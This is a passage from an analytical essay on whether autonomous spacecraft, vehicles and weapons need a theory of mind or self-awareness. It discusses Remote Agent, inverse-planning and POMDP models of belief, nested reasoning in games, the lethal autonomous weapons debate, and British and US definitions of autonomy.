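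If a scientist asked for a picture of an erupting volcano, the software could decide to take another the next time the satellite passed over. According to NASA, getting a picture had previously required 67 steps, and the software removed many of the manual ones. It could also choose which data to send down, because the satellite could transmit only a limited amount, according to JPL, the NASA laboratory that developed the software. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) gives its purpose as better and more timely scientific data.

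Engineers also used the satellite to test self-diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*, an article on Space.com, reports encouraging results from a more powerful version of Livingstone, again with simulated faults.

The satellite was built to last a year and worked for more than 16, until NASA decommissioned it on 30 March 2017 (*Orbital ATK Concludes 17 Years EO 1 Mission Support*, Via Satellite, 2017). Its long life is weak evidence of how well the planning software worked, since the software arrived three years after launch. The software's own record matters more, because it did useful scientific work, whereas Remote Agent's earlier test had lasted only days. Scientists told the software what to look for, and it did this work without a model of what they believed.

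### What engineers meant by "self-awareness"

NASA scientists described Remote Agent as the precursor of "self-aware" robots, according to JPL's *Futuristic Software Demonstrated on Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award*. "Self-aware" does not necessarily mean conscious here, because engineers also use the term for something much more ordinary.

The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) describes the main parts of an uncrewed vehicle's control system. The planner receives "situation-awareness information" from the sensors and "self-awareness information" from a monitoring and diagnosis system, which detects faults and identifies the failed component. The planner can then change the mission, or the vehicle can switch to a spare component. For example, an underwater vehicle with a failing motor might shorten its route.

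Self-awareness in this sense is even narrower than a self-model. It covers the vehicle's health but not its position. Position counts as situation information because a digital map shows the vehicle among the known threats, targets, obstacles and friendly forces. Perry's lost hiker would therefore have a problem with situation awareness rather than self-awareness. The vehicle needs both kinds of information to plan.

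The vehicles of 2005 seldom used diagnosis in this way. Their built-in tests mostly helped maintenance crews, and people usually changed the plan when something unexpected happened. This shows that a vehicle can do without much self-awareness if people do the replanning, but it doesn't show that a vehicle could do so without their help.

People also handled most of the tasks that might have required a theory of mind. Even for highly autonomous systems, the National Research Council expected humans to set the objectives and rules of engagement and to authorise the use of weapons. The digital map recorded where threats were, but not what an enemy believed or intended. Vehicles working as a team could send each other their plans, so they did not have to guess one another's intentions, but an enemy would not share its plans with them.

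### How much of the claim survives

Remote Agent had goals, limits and many steps to carry out, and it changed its plan when something went wrong. Its planner tracked the camera, navigation, engine, pointing, power and its own work, but not what anyone believed or felt. This is enough to refute the claim that every unsupervised mission needs a theory of mind. People had to rescue the first run, but the software fault they diagnosed and the new schedule they wrote had nothing to do with other minds.

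By contrast, a planner that works forward from the craft's present state needs a description of that state, so planners of this kind require at least a minimal self-model. A fuller one, such as Livingstone's, is probably a large advantage rather than a requirement. Except during critical manoeuvres, earlier spacecraft usually responded to a fault by going into a safe state and waiting for help from the ground, which protected the craft but interrupted the mission. Nobody flew Remote Agent without Livingstone to measure the difference, and the faults it overcame were simulated. Engineers had also written Livingstone's model by hand, whereas some later robots learned models of their own bodies.

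Defenders of the claim can also object that these were narrow systems with no other agents around them, and that people had foreseen most of the situations they would meet. The history of Remote Agent supports this objection. Writing its goals was a "black art" that only one or two members of the team had mastered. In the last months before the flight, the team often responded to a bug by restricting the test so that the bug would not matter, instead of changing the software. Late tests showed that at about 0.5% of possible starting times, the planner would fail to find a plan in time, so the team prepared procedures for that too.

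This shows how far Remote Agent was from a general AI. But the engineers had mostly foreseen the behaviour of switches, engines and asteroids, which a theory of mind would not have helped to predict. Narrowness is also becoming a weaker objection, since a language model has now planned drives for a Mars rover.

The lack of other agents around Deep Space 1 is a much more serious limitation. Nothing near it could be misled, frightened or hostile, and its operators had stated its goals so precisely that it never had to work out what they meant. Its success is therefore almost no evidence about whether a mission needs a theory of mind when other people's decisions affect the outcome or the instructions are vague.

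In the fictional log of the 1980 Titan explorer, the highest-priority landing sites are those with signs of carbon-based life or of structures made by intelligent beings. The craft finds neither. If it had found such structures with their builders still living there, it would have had to predict how they would react to a machine landing among them, and its only preparation would have been a general ability to form hypotheses.

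## Planning methods that represent other minds, 1985 to 2017

The planner on Deep Space 1 did not have to represent other minds because there were none near the spacecraft. A planner whose plans involve people usually has to represent at least a little about their minds. When Moore's robot of 1985 lacked Mike's phone number, it could plan to ask a colleague, but that step makes sense only if the planner has some record that the colleague may know the number. Over the next three decades, researchers found ways for planners to represent much more about people, including their habits, goals, false beliefs and guesses about the planner itself.

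### Habits and goals

A behaviour model is the simplest way to add people to a plan. The planner treats their actions as part of how the world changes, like the weather. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, first published in 2005, call such models "subintentional". The crudest one assumes that a person is equally likely to take any available action. A better one estimates from past behaviour how often they take each action. A finite-state controller is more powerful still. It is a small machine whose output depends on what it has observed so far, and it could represent a guard who shuts a gate after every alarm.

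Past frequencies are little help when someone faces an obstacle that the planner has never seen them deal with. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, got around this by assuming that people take fairly efficient routes to their goals. A planner normally starts with a goal and works out what to do. They ran the calculation backwards, from what someone did to the goals that would explain it, using Bayes' rule:

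> P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left side is the probability that a person has a certain goal, given what they did and where. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program computes the right side for every candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to 1. The first term on the right comes from an ordinary planner and is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way, allowing for the fact that people don't always take the best route. The second term is how likely the goal was before the person moved.

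Suppose places A and B both lie beyond a wall, and a gap in the wall is a short cut to B. Someone walks round the end of the wall instead. If people heading for A go round the end 80% of the time and people heading for B do so 40% of the time, and both goals were equally likely at first, A is now twice as likely as B. Baker and colleagues showed similar animations to 16 people, who also rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest steps fitted both goals equally well.

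Across 99 animations, their best model had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But a simple rule based only on which goal the figure had last moved towards reached 0.96. In a later experiment, 23 people watched a figure make its way to a goal, sometimes with detours, and then predicted its path from a new starting point. A model that allowed for a stop along the way had a correlation of 0.96 with their predictions, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the rule and −0.03 for the simplest inverse-planning model, which gave the figure a single fixed goal. A model that assumes people act rationally therefore also needs the right kind of goal among its candidates.

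All these figures measure agreement with human judgements about scripted animations. They show that the method makes much the same inferences as people, but not that these inferences would be right about real people or would improve a plan.

The 2009 models also assume that everyone sees everything and so has accurate beliefs. This is close to the partial theory of mind that Premack and Woodruff considered for Sarah, which covers purpose but not knowledge. A vehicle using such a model could work out that evacuees are heading for the bridge, but it could not represent their false belief that a delivery is due there. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to scenes with several figures, where one may be trying to help or obstruct another.

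### Beliefs and desires together

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added beliefs that can be wrong. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office on a campus that Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit. The campus has two parking spaces for them, so at least one truck is always missing. He can see the Korean truck in the near space but walks past it and round a building until he can see the far space, where the Lebanese truck is parked. He then goes back to the Korean truck.

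Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck would be in the far space. A model whose possible goals are limited to the things present cannot reach this conclusion, because the Mexican truck never appears. Like Maxi in the chocolate story, the student has a false belief about where something is, but here the observer must infer that belief from his actions.

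Baker and colleagues described the student as solving a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard way of describing planning with incomplete information. A POMDP specifies:

- the states the world could be in;
- the actions the agent can take;
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another;
- the observations the agent can receive;
- the probability of each observation, depending on the state and the action;
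- the reward for each action in each state.

The agent cannot see the state directly, so it assigns a probability to every possible state and updates these probabilities, which are its beliefs, after each action and observation. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time. These may include actions that only gather information, such as walking round a building to look.

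The observer runs this in reverse. For a single action, the formula is:

> P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percepts, old belief) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term gives the starting probabilities for what the student believes, what he wants and where the trucks are. The next terms give, in order, what he can see from where he stands, how that changes his beliefs and what he is likely to do as a result. Walking past the Korean truck takes effort, so he probably expected something better. He turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so it was not what he had hoped for.

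The researchers compared the model's inferences with the judgements of 16 people in 73 scenarios. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When they changed the model so that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation fell to about zero for beliefs and to 0.72 for desires, because it is hard to tell what people want without considering what they think is available. A rule based on motion cues nearly matched the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but reached only 0.62 on desires.

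In a second experiment, people could not see where each food cart was and had to infer it from the movements of someone who could. The full model reached 0.91 and the motion rule 0.61, even though the researchers had refitted the rule with 48 separate weights. A planner could use this kind of inference directly. For example, a vehicle could detect that every driver ahead is turning back and infer that the road may be blocked before its camera shows the obstacle.

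Representing a person's beliefs is useful only if they might differ from the facts. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use a language model to build models of rational agents from a description. They point out that a model can leave out a person's beliefs when that person can see everything.

### When a model of minds improves a plan

Whether an engineer should put beliefs into a planner depends on what the planner would do without them. Let *m* stand for what it can find out about someone's mind, such as whether a guard has probably heard of a delivery. Without this information, the planner has to choose one action for all cases, and the best it can expect is:

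> V₀ = the highest, over all actions, of (the action's value averaged over *m*)

With the information, it can choose separately in each case:

> V₁ = the average over *m* of (the highest value of any action, given *m*)

V₁ is never lower than V₀, because the planner can always ignore the information. The two are equal when the same action is best whatever *m* turns out to be. So a model of someone's mind adds value only if that person's actions affect the outcome, the model changes the planner's prediction of those actions, and the new prediction changes the planner's best action.

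Suppose a supply vehicle can take a short road past a guarded gate or a long road around it. On the short road, the vehicle earns 10 points if the gate opens and nothing if it stays shut. On the long road, it always earns 6. The guard opens the gate if he believes a delivery is due. He learns of deliveries by radio, which works on 75% of days. The gate opens on 90% of the days when the radio works and 10% of the days when it doesn't, so it opens on 70% of days overall.

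A planner that has only the 70% figure calculates that the short road is worth 7 points and always takes it. A planner that tracks what the guard is likely to believe checks whether the radio worked. The short road is worth 9 points if it did and only 1 if it didn't, in which case the planner takes the long road. If the vehicle can repeat the notice another way, losing 1 point but restoring the 90% chance, the short road is worth 8 points even when the radio is down.

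| Planner | Radio works (75% of days) | Radio down (25% of days) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the 70% average | Short road, 9 | Short road, 1 | 7.0 |
| Tracks the guard's belief | Short road, 9 | Long road, 6 | 8.25 |
| Tracks the belief and can repeat the notice | Short road, 9 | Repeats notice, short road, 8 | 8.75 |
| Follows a learned rule, "radio down, gate shut" | Short road, 9 | Long road, 6 | 8.25 |

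The benefit disappears if the long road earns too little. If it earns only 0.5 points and the vehicle cannot repeat the notice, the short road is better even with the radio down, so both planners take it every day and earn 7. The belief model still predicts the gate far more accurately, but the prediction does not change what the vehicle does. The benefit also disappears if the long road earns more than 9, because the vehicle should then always take it. Between these extremes, the gain is largest, at 1.5 points, when the long road earns 7, the same as taking the short road every day.

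A belief model can make results worse if the planner's probabilities are wrong, because the proof that V₁ is never lower than V₀ assumes they are correct. Suppose the guard also has a printed timetable, and the gate opens on 70% of days whether or not the radio works. A planner that wrongly assumes the guard's beliefs depend on the radio will still take the long road when the radio is down. It will average 6.75 points, less than the 7 it would earn by using the simple average.

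The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for the view that the mission requires a theory of mind. A planner with data from enough days can learn that the gate usually stays shut when the radio is down, without representing what the guard believes. With this rule, it chooses between the two roads exactly as well as the belief model does. Povinelli and Vonk made the same argument about chimpanzees, and an engineer can check this version of it.

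The belief model has an advantage in new situations because it represents why the radio matters. If the radio is down but a courier has already told the guard about the delivery, the rule still predicts a shut gate, while the belief model predicts an open one. If the radio works but the guard is away from his desk, the rule predicts an open gate and the belief model predicts a shut one. The belief model can also suggest repeating the notice when nobody has tried it before, since repeating it is meant to change what the guard believes. A planner with only the rule would have to find out by trial whether repeating the notice works.

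The vehicle can also lose points by learning the rule from experience. Each time it tries the short road with the radio down, it scores an average of 5 points less than it would on the long road. A belief model might avoid some of that loss, but only if someone has given it, or it has learned elsewhere, the information that guards act on notices and that notices can arrive in several ways.

With enough varied examples, a behaviour model could also learn that couriers and telephones have the same effect as the radio. It could store this most simply as a single internal variable that any successful notice switches on and that opens the gate. That variable would be hard to distinguish from a simple representation of the guard's belief. The disagreement would then be partly about what to call the variable, although the two planners would have acquired it in different ways.

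### Models of what others think of oneself

So far, the guard has had no opinion of the vehicle. Suppose thieves have used a forged notice, so he now opens the gate only if he thinks the vehicle is genuine. If he also knows that thieves prefer to arrive at dusk, the vehicle has a reason to come at noon, but the planner can find that reason only by representing what the guard thinks about the vehicle.

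Logic can express such nested beliefs directly. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner whose states and goals can include sentences such as "Jack believes that Jill believes there is one block on the table." The researchers wanted a meeting room that could help its occupants, for instance by alerting someone who had missed part of a discussion and was acting on outdated information. Ordinary logic is unsuitable for this because it allows one name to replace another for the same person. If Moe is the most responsible member of a team, and someone knows that the most responsible member is the manager, ordinary logic would conclude that they know Moe is the manager, though they may not. The design gives the room's software a theory of mind without requiring phenomenal consciousness or even a more limited form of self-consciousness.

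Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi developed a probabilistic version, the interactive POMDP. It adds models of other agents to the possible states of the world. Intentional models attribute beliefs, preferences and rational choices to the other agent, while subintentional models do not. As in the food-truck model, a planner cannot see another agent's beliefs directly. It can change them only by doing something that the other agent can observe.

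They tested this on a game. In the one-player version, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The player gains 10 points for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 each time they listen for a growl. They hear the growl from the tiger's door 85% of the time. After one growl, opening the other door would lose 6.5 points on average, so it is better to listen again. A second growl from the same side makes the player 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door would then gain about 6.7 points on average.

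Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi then added a second player. When either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random position, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Players can hear doors creak with 90% accuracy. An ordinary POMDP treats the second player as noise that opens each door 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing, while an interactive POMDP tracks what the second player has probably heard.

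With one turn left, the two methods do equally well, because the other player can no longer affect the result. With two turns left, the interactive POMDP does better, but only because it accounts for how many turns the other player has left. Tracking the other player's beliefs helps with three or more turns left. In one case, it raises the estimated chance that the other player will just listen from 80% to 97%. A player who hears a door creak can infer that the tiger has probably moved and that the other player, who has also lost track of it, will not open a door for the next two turns. Two matching growls are then enough for the player to act on.

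Modelling the other player's beliefs clearly improved the plan here, but the comparison was easy because the alternative treated the other player as fixed noise. A behaviour model that had learned "a creak is followed by two quiet turns" might recover much of the gain. The calculation also assumed that the planner knew everything about the other player except what that player believed. If no other agent is present, an interactive POMDP reduces to an ordinary one, so the same method could plan for a rover on an empty planet without representing other minds.

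Each agent can model the other's model of it, and this nesting can continue for ever. Minsky's self-model avoided such a regress by leaving out the copy of itself, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting at a chosen level. A level-0 planner treats other agents only as noise, a level-1 planner models them as level-0 planners, a level-2 planner can model them as level-1 planners, and so on. Any such planner may fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does.

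The computation grows exponentially with the number of levels. If the planner considers at most *M* models per level, solving *l* levels requires solving on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that means about ten POMDPs for one level, a hundred for two and a thousand for three. Even one POMDP can be very hard to solve. With a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, so no program can solve every case.

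Engineers therefore use approximations. Baker and colleagues noted in 2017 that modern solvers could handle ordinary POMDPs with millions of states. For nested POMDPs, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replaced full sets of beliefs with samples at each level. This reduces the computation needed to track beliefs but not the number of possible plans. Another method handles long plans better, but *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reports that the nested belief that method must store grows exponentially with the number of steps the other agent plans ahead.

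### How much each further level helps

Since each level costs so much, it matters how much it adds. To find out, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, made simulated players compete in four games. The simplest was rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that both players have mostly played paper so far:

- A zero-order player considers only what the opponent has done. It expects more paper and plays scissors.
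- A first-order player considers what the opponent expects. The opponent has seen a lot of paper and will probably play scissors, so this player chooses rock.
- A second-order player assumes that the opponent is reasoning in the first-order way. The opponent will expect scissors and play rock, so this player chooses paper.

The zero-order player has a behaviour model. The others predict by simulation, applying their own way of deciding to the opponent's position. Cuzzolin recommends the same approach for a machine that meets someone it knows nothing about. A form of self-model thus serves as part of a theory of mind, as Minsky had suspected it might. But the method works only as far as the two agents are alike, and de Weerd and colleagues warn that even slight differences in what the players value can make the prediction wrong. Their players therefore track their confidence in each level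 of reasoning and can fall back on a lower one if the opponent is simpler than they assumed.

The other games tested whether the results depended on the simplicity of rock-paper-scissors. One had five actions, each with one winning reply. Another also had five actions but two winning replies to each, which makes an opponent harder to predict. In the fourth, players bid tokens worth 1 to 5 over five rounds and could use each token only once, so they had to plan ahead.

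In all four games, first-order and second-order players clearly beat opponents with less theory of mind, but third-order reasoning added little. In trading simulations, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found that first-order reasoning led to better trades and second-order reasoning to better ones still, with diminishing returns after that. Since nesting also takes computation, these results suggest that a planner should rarely go beyond two levels. However, the researchers had built the opponents to reason in these ways, and an enemy pilot may be predictable in other ways or not at all.

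In the 2013 games, a player without any theory of mind can also avoid losing on average by choosing at random, which leaves no pattern for an opponent to exploit. Two perfectly rational players with unlimited theory of mind, each knowing that the other is rational, would also play at random. Theory of mind is useful in these games for beating opponents who have habits or who reason to a limited depth. In a rock-paper-scissors programming contest in 2000, random play earned only an average score. The winning program looked for patterns in its opponents' play and allowed for the possibility that they were looking for patterns in its own.

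The equivalent on a mission would be a convoy that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good roads. An ambusher who can cover only one road will choose the wrong one half the time, whatever the convoy's planner understands about ambushers. A planner that could tell which road the ambusher expected the convoy to take would do better than the coin toss, but it would do worse if the ambusher had anticipated its reasoning. Agents trained by self-play later faced the same problem in much harder games.

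## Theory of mind and self-awareness enter definitions of autonomy, 2009 to 2019

An armed robot that misreads a person may kill a civilian. From about 2009, roboticists, philosophers and campaigners argued over whether a machine needs emotions, or an understanding of other minds, before anyone should let it choose its own targets. Few of them doubted that engineers could build a machine that fired without human approval, so their arguments bear mainly on whether armies should use one, and much less on whether a machine could carry out a mission without humans.

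### Robots without fear or anger

The Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, drew on his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* to give six reasons why future robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do:

- A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of its target.
- It may one day have better sensors than a soldier's eyes and ears.
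- Its designers can leave out fear, anger and frustration.
- It need not bend new information to fit what it already expects, a habit that Arkin thought partly explained why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It can combine information from more sources, and do so faster.
- It can watch the soldiers it works with and report their violations.

Arkin's evidence on soldiers came largely from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% admitted to mistreating noncombatants, for example by kicking them or needlessly destroying their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

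These figures make it plausible that anger leads to abuse, although heavy combat may cause both. They also show how far soldiers fall short of the law, but not that a robot would do better. A robot without anger may still kill more civilians than an angry soldier does if it cannot tell them from combatants. Arkin listed telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" he had yet to solve.

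In Arkin's design, a component he called the ethical governor sat between the robot's planner and its weapons and blocked any attack that broke a rule. The design also included some emotion, in a component that kept a number for guilt. The number rose when an attack did more harm than the robot had predicted, and as it rose, the robot lost the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. McCarthy had imagined a number for "level of fear" as something designers should avoid, but Arkin's number is much less worrying because it can only take weapons away.

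Human Rights Watch's report *Losing Humanity* (2012) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its main reply to Arkin was that emotions also restrain soldiers. If a child points a gun at a soldier, the law may allow the soldier to shoot, but a soldier who thinks of their own children might hold fire and try to capture the child instead. A robot cannot identify with anyone, so it would lack this restraint.

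The example is less of a problem for Arkin than it looks. A robot that does not have to protect itself could follow a rule never to shoot at a child who threatens only the robot. Even without compassion, it would then spare the child more reliably than a frightened soldier would. But someone has to think of that rule beforehand, whereas compassion can also restrain a soldier in a situation nobody foresaw. Neither side had figures on how many civilians compassion saves or how many fear and anger kill.

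Human Rights Watch had a stronger point about dictators. Even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, while robots would obey. Arkin's rules would not prevent this, because the dictator could delete them. A theory of mind would not help either, because a robot that understood how frightened a crowd was could use that knowledge to disperse it or to trap it. The argument from compassion depends on caring about what people feel, which understanding their feelings does not guarantee.

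Human Rights Watch also touched on self-awareness when it argued that the threat of punishment affects a robot's decisions only if the robot understands that it would be punished. The law would therefore have to hold a person responsible, but the group thought that nobody, from the commander to the manufacturer, could fairly be blamed.

### Telling civilians from fighters

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who did the technical review of *Losing Humanity*, thought robots could not do what Arkin hoped. In "The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare" (2012), he named three things they lacked. Their sensors could tell that something was a human being, but not much more. They had no usable definition of a civilian, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Even with perfect sensors and a perfect definition,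 they would lack the common sense to understand what was going on around them.

He also divided the law's demand for proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that will do the least damage around a given target, and Sharkey accepted that software could help with this. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth any civilian deaths.

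Sharkey's first point is the most outdated, because software now recognises people, weapons and uniforms far better than it did in 2012. The second also applies to soldiers, who learn to recognise civilians from examples and experience, as a machine might. Only the third bears on theory of mind. Language models now have much of the everyday knowledge that Sharkey thought machines lacked, but it is easier to know that parents run after their children than to recognise, from a moving camera and within seconds, that a parent is doing so.

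Sharkey's "common sense" covers a great deal. The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello made a more specific claim in "Robotic Warfare: Some Challenges in Moving from Noncivilian to Civilian Theaters" (2012). Their argument has three steps:

1. Where civilians are present, a robot cannot assume that everyone it meets is a combatant, so it has to work out who is.
2. This often means working out what people intend.
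3. People's intentions depend partly on their emotions. A system without emotions cannot use its own feelings to predict what others feel or will do.

Human Rights Watch adopted this argument and illustrated it with a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, while a robot might detect only someone running at it and two people with weapons.

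The third step is the weakest because it assumes that a machine predicts other people by working out what it would feel in their place. De Weerd and colleagues' simulated players worked roughly like this, but the food-truck model of Baker and colleagues did not. It inferred that a student wanted Mexican food, though the program could not feel hunger. Programmers can also describe how fear changes what people do, and a machine can reason with that description without being afraid, although a street in wartime is much harder to describe than a campus with food trucks. So the argument may show that a robot needs to represent emotions, but it gives no reason to think the robot must have them.

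The word "often" in the second step also matters. A rule against firing at unarmed people would protect the mother regardless of what anyone thought she intended. The children are a harder case, partly because the robot has to see that their guns are toys. A robot that can safely wait and look again has a good chance of finding out. Caution and better cameras can therefore prevent some of the mistakes that Guarini and Bello relied on theory of mind to prevent.

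Another way to avoid the problem is to keep robots away from civilians. In a magazine debate in 2015, Arkin recommended autonomous weapons only for limited uses, such as guarding the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, finding snipers, clearing rooms, and high-intensity war between states. They would have to meet a standard he called "bounded morality", which means behaving properly in the situations their designers prepared them for. His position is close to that of Guarini and Bello, whose doubts were about moving robots from places without civilians to places with them. Clearing rooms doesn't fit well with the other uses, though, because the people in a room may well be civilians.

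In the abstract of *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin (2014) wrote that it remained to be seen how far robots could obey the law as well as soldiers do without copying all of a human's moral faculties.

### Surrender and hostile intent

Surrender is a weaker case for theory of mind than the legal wording suggests, because software could learn to recognise most signals of surrender as patterns of behaviour. The 1977 protocol protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. An attacker therefore has to recognise the expression of the intention, and people invented conventional signals such as white flags and raised hands so that a stranger would not have to guess. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to a US Navy drone, and its operators, watching a video screen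 on a battleship, understood the gesture at once.

Surrender is hard to judge when the signal is missing or false. The law also protects a soldier who is too badly wounded to raise his hands, because he can no longer fight, but the robot has to judge this from his condition. Other soldiers may pretend to surrender, and if the robot always holds its fire when it sees raised hands, they can approach it safely. Foreseeing this trick requires thinking about what the enemy believes the robot will do, which is the second-order reasoning that helped in de Weerd's games. The officer who writes the robot's procedure can do this thinking. The trick gains the enemy much less if the robot must tell people by loudspeaker to lie down away from their weapons, and must keep its distance until they do.

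Hostile intent has no agreed signal, since an attacker usually tries to hide it. Suppose a robot guards a checkpoint and switches on a red light to stop approaching cars. One car in 1,000 carries an attacker. The attacker ignores the light 90% of the time, and ordinary drivers miss it 5% of the time. Of every 1,000 cars, about 50 ordinary drivers and 0.9 attackers will fail to stop. So fewer than 2% of the cars that fail to stop carry an attacker, and a robot that fired at all of them would kill more than 50 innocent drivers for each attacker.

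Now suppose the robot first sounds a siren. Most of the ordinary drivers had not seen the light, so 90% of them now stop, while only 10% of the attackers do. This leaves about five ordinary drivers and 0.8 attackers, and the chance that a car still coming is hostile rises to 14%. Even then, raising a barrier would be far better than shooting.

The siren is useful because it changes what drivers believe. A robot that represented their beliefs might think of using it unprompted, much as a supply vehicle with a model of the guard could think of repeating its notice. But armies already give soldiers a list of warnings to work through before they fire. A robot could follow the same list without modeling drivers' beliefs itself, because the officers who wrote it used their own theory of mind.

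Drivers' emotions matter here as well. If sirens frighten some drivers into accelerating, a car that speeds up is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. The robot's designers need to know this, and they could learn it from psychology or from recordings of earlier checkpoints. But they cannot write a procedure for a situation they have not imagined, and the case for giving the robot its own theory of mind is strongest in those situations.

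### "In effect, be self-aware"

During this dispute, British officers were trying to settle what "autonomous" meant. Manufacturers used the word for almost anything that flew without constant steering. In March 2011, the UK Ministry of Defence distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Note 2/11). An automated system follows preset rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Using this understanding and what it perceives, it can choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

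The second chapter infers from these definitions that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware". Their responses would be indistinguishable from, or better than, those of a crewed aircraft, and they would need the same understanding of a situation as a human. The Ministry of Defence concluded that no unmanned aircraft then in service or in development was autonomous. A system would count as automated, however complicated its rules, until it reached human levels of understanding.

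The Ministry's deduction does not follow from its own definition, which requires an autonomous system to understand what its commander wants, perceive its surroundings and choose what to do, but does not mention understanding itself. One could argue, as Minsky did, that any good planner must also represent its own resources, but the note does not make this argument or explain what "self-aware" means. The words "in effect" suggest that the Ministry meant behaviour rather than experience. The note was also more tentative than later quotations suggest. According to its preface, it was an attempt to stimulate debate and does not represent a consensus.

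"Understanding higher-level intent" is closer to a theory of mind, in this case of the mind of the system's own commander. Suppose an officer sends an aircraft to photograph a bridge because a convoy needs to cross the river. The bridge has collapsed, but trucks are using a ford nearby. An aircraft that followed the order literally would photograph only the ruins, while one that understood its purpose would photograph the ford as well. It could work out what the officer wants, or the officer could have entered the purpose in the order, as "find a place where the convoy can cross", in a form the planner could use. Remote Agent, the software that ran Deep Space 1, received its goals in the second way and chose its own activities to meet them. The Ministry did not define "understanding", so it is unclear whether Remote Agent understood its goals in the Ministry's sense.

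The UK Ministry of Defence withdrew the note six years later. The terminology chapter of its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) repeats the 2011 definition of an autonomous system word for word but omits the sentence about self-awareness. It adds that Britain had no fully autonomous weapon systems and no intention of developing them, and that such systems were unlikely to exist "for many years, if at all".

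Together, the definition and the promise committed Britain to very little. A drone that chose and bombed its own targets by following a complicated set of rules would count as merely automated, so Britain could build it without breaking the promise. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made a similar criticism in its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* It found the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments, which required much less of a system for it to count as autonomous. The committee thought this made it harder for Britain to take part in international debates on autonomous weapons and for anyone to agree on a common definition. It asked the government to align its definition with those used in the rest of the world. The government replied that the Ministry had no plans to change it.

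The Ministry has since archived the 2017 publication. Its 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, took a different approach and ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This sets a requirement for the people around the weapon but none for what the weapon understands. A second Lords committee examined AI in weapons in 2023 and found that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. The government argued that a definition could soon become out of date.

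### Defining autonomy by what a weapon does

The US Department of Defense had avoided the difficulty in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09, which defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. A system still counts as autonomous if someone is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

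These definitions make no reference to understanding, intent or self-awareness. An inspector can apply them by finding out who picks the target. They also classify many systems differently from the British ones:

| System | British definition, 2011 and 2017 | US definition, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that, once launched, bombs any enemy radar that switches on | Automated | Autonomous weapon |
| Drone that bombs only the building its operator chose | Automated | Semi-autonomous weapon |
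| Unarmed aircraft that works out from its commander's purpose what to photograph | Autonomous | Outside the definition, because it is not a weapon |

A drone that chooses its own targets may understand very little, which is a good reason to regulate it. The British definition excluded such a weapon, because of its lack of understanding, from the category that raised the most serious legal and moral questions. The American definition includes it, and is therefore more useful for deciding which weapons need special scrutiny. But the American definition covers only the choice of target, not the ability to plan a whole mission, which the British wording at least tried to describe.

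Neither definition is evidence that a mission needs a theory of mind or self-awareness. The British definition of "autonomous" includes something like them, much as Hendrycks and colleagues included theory of mind in their definition of general AI.

### Hintze's four types

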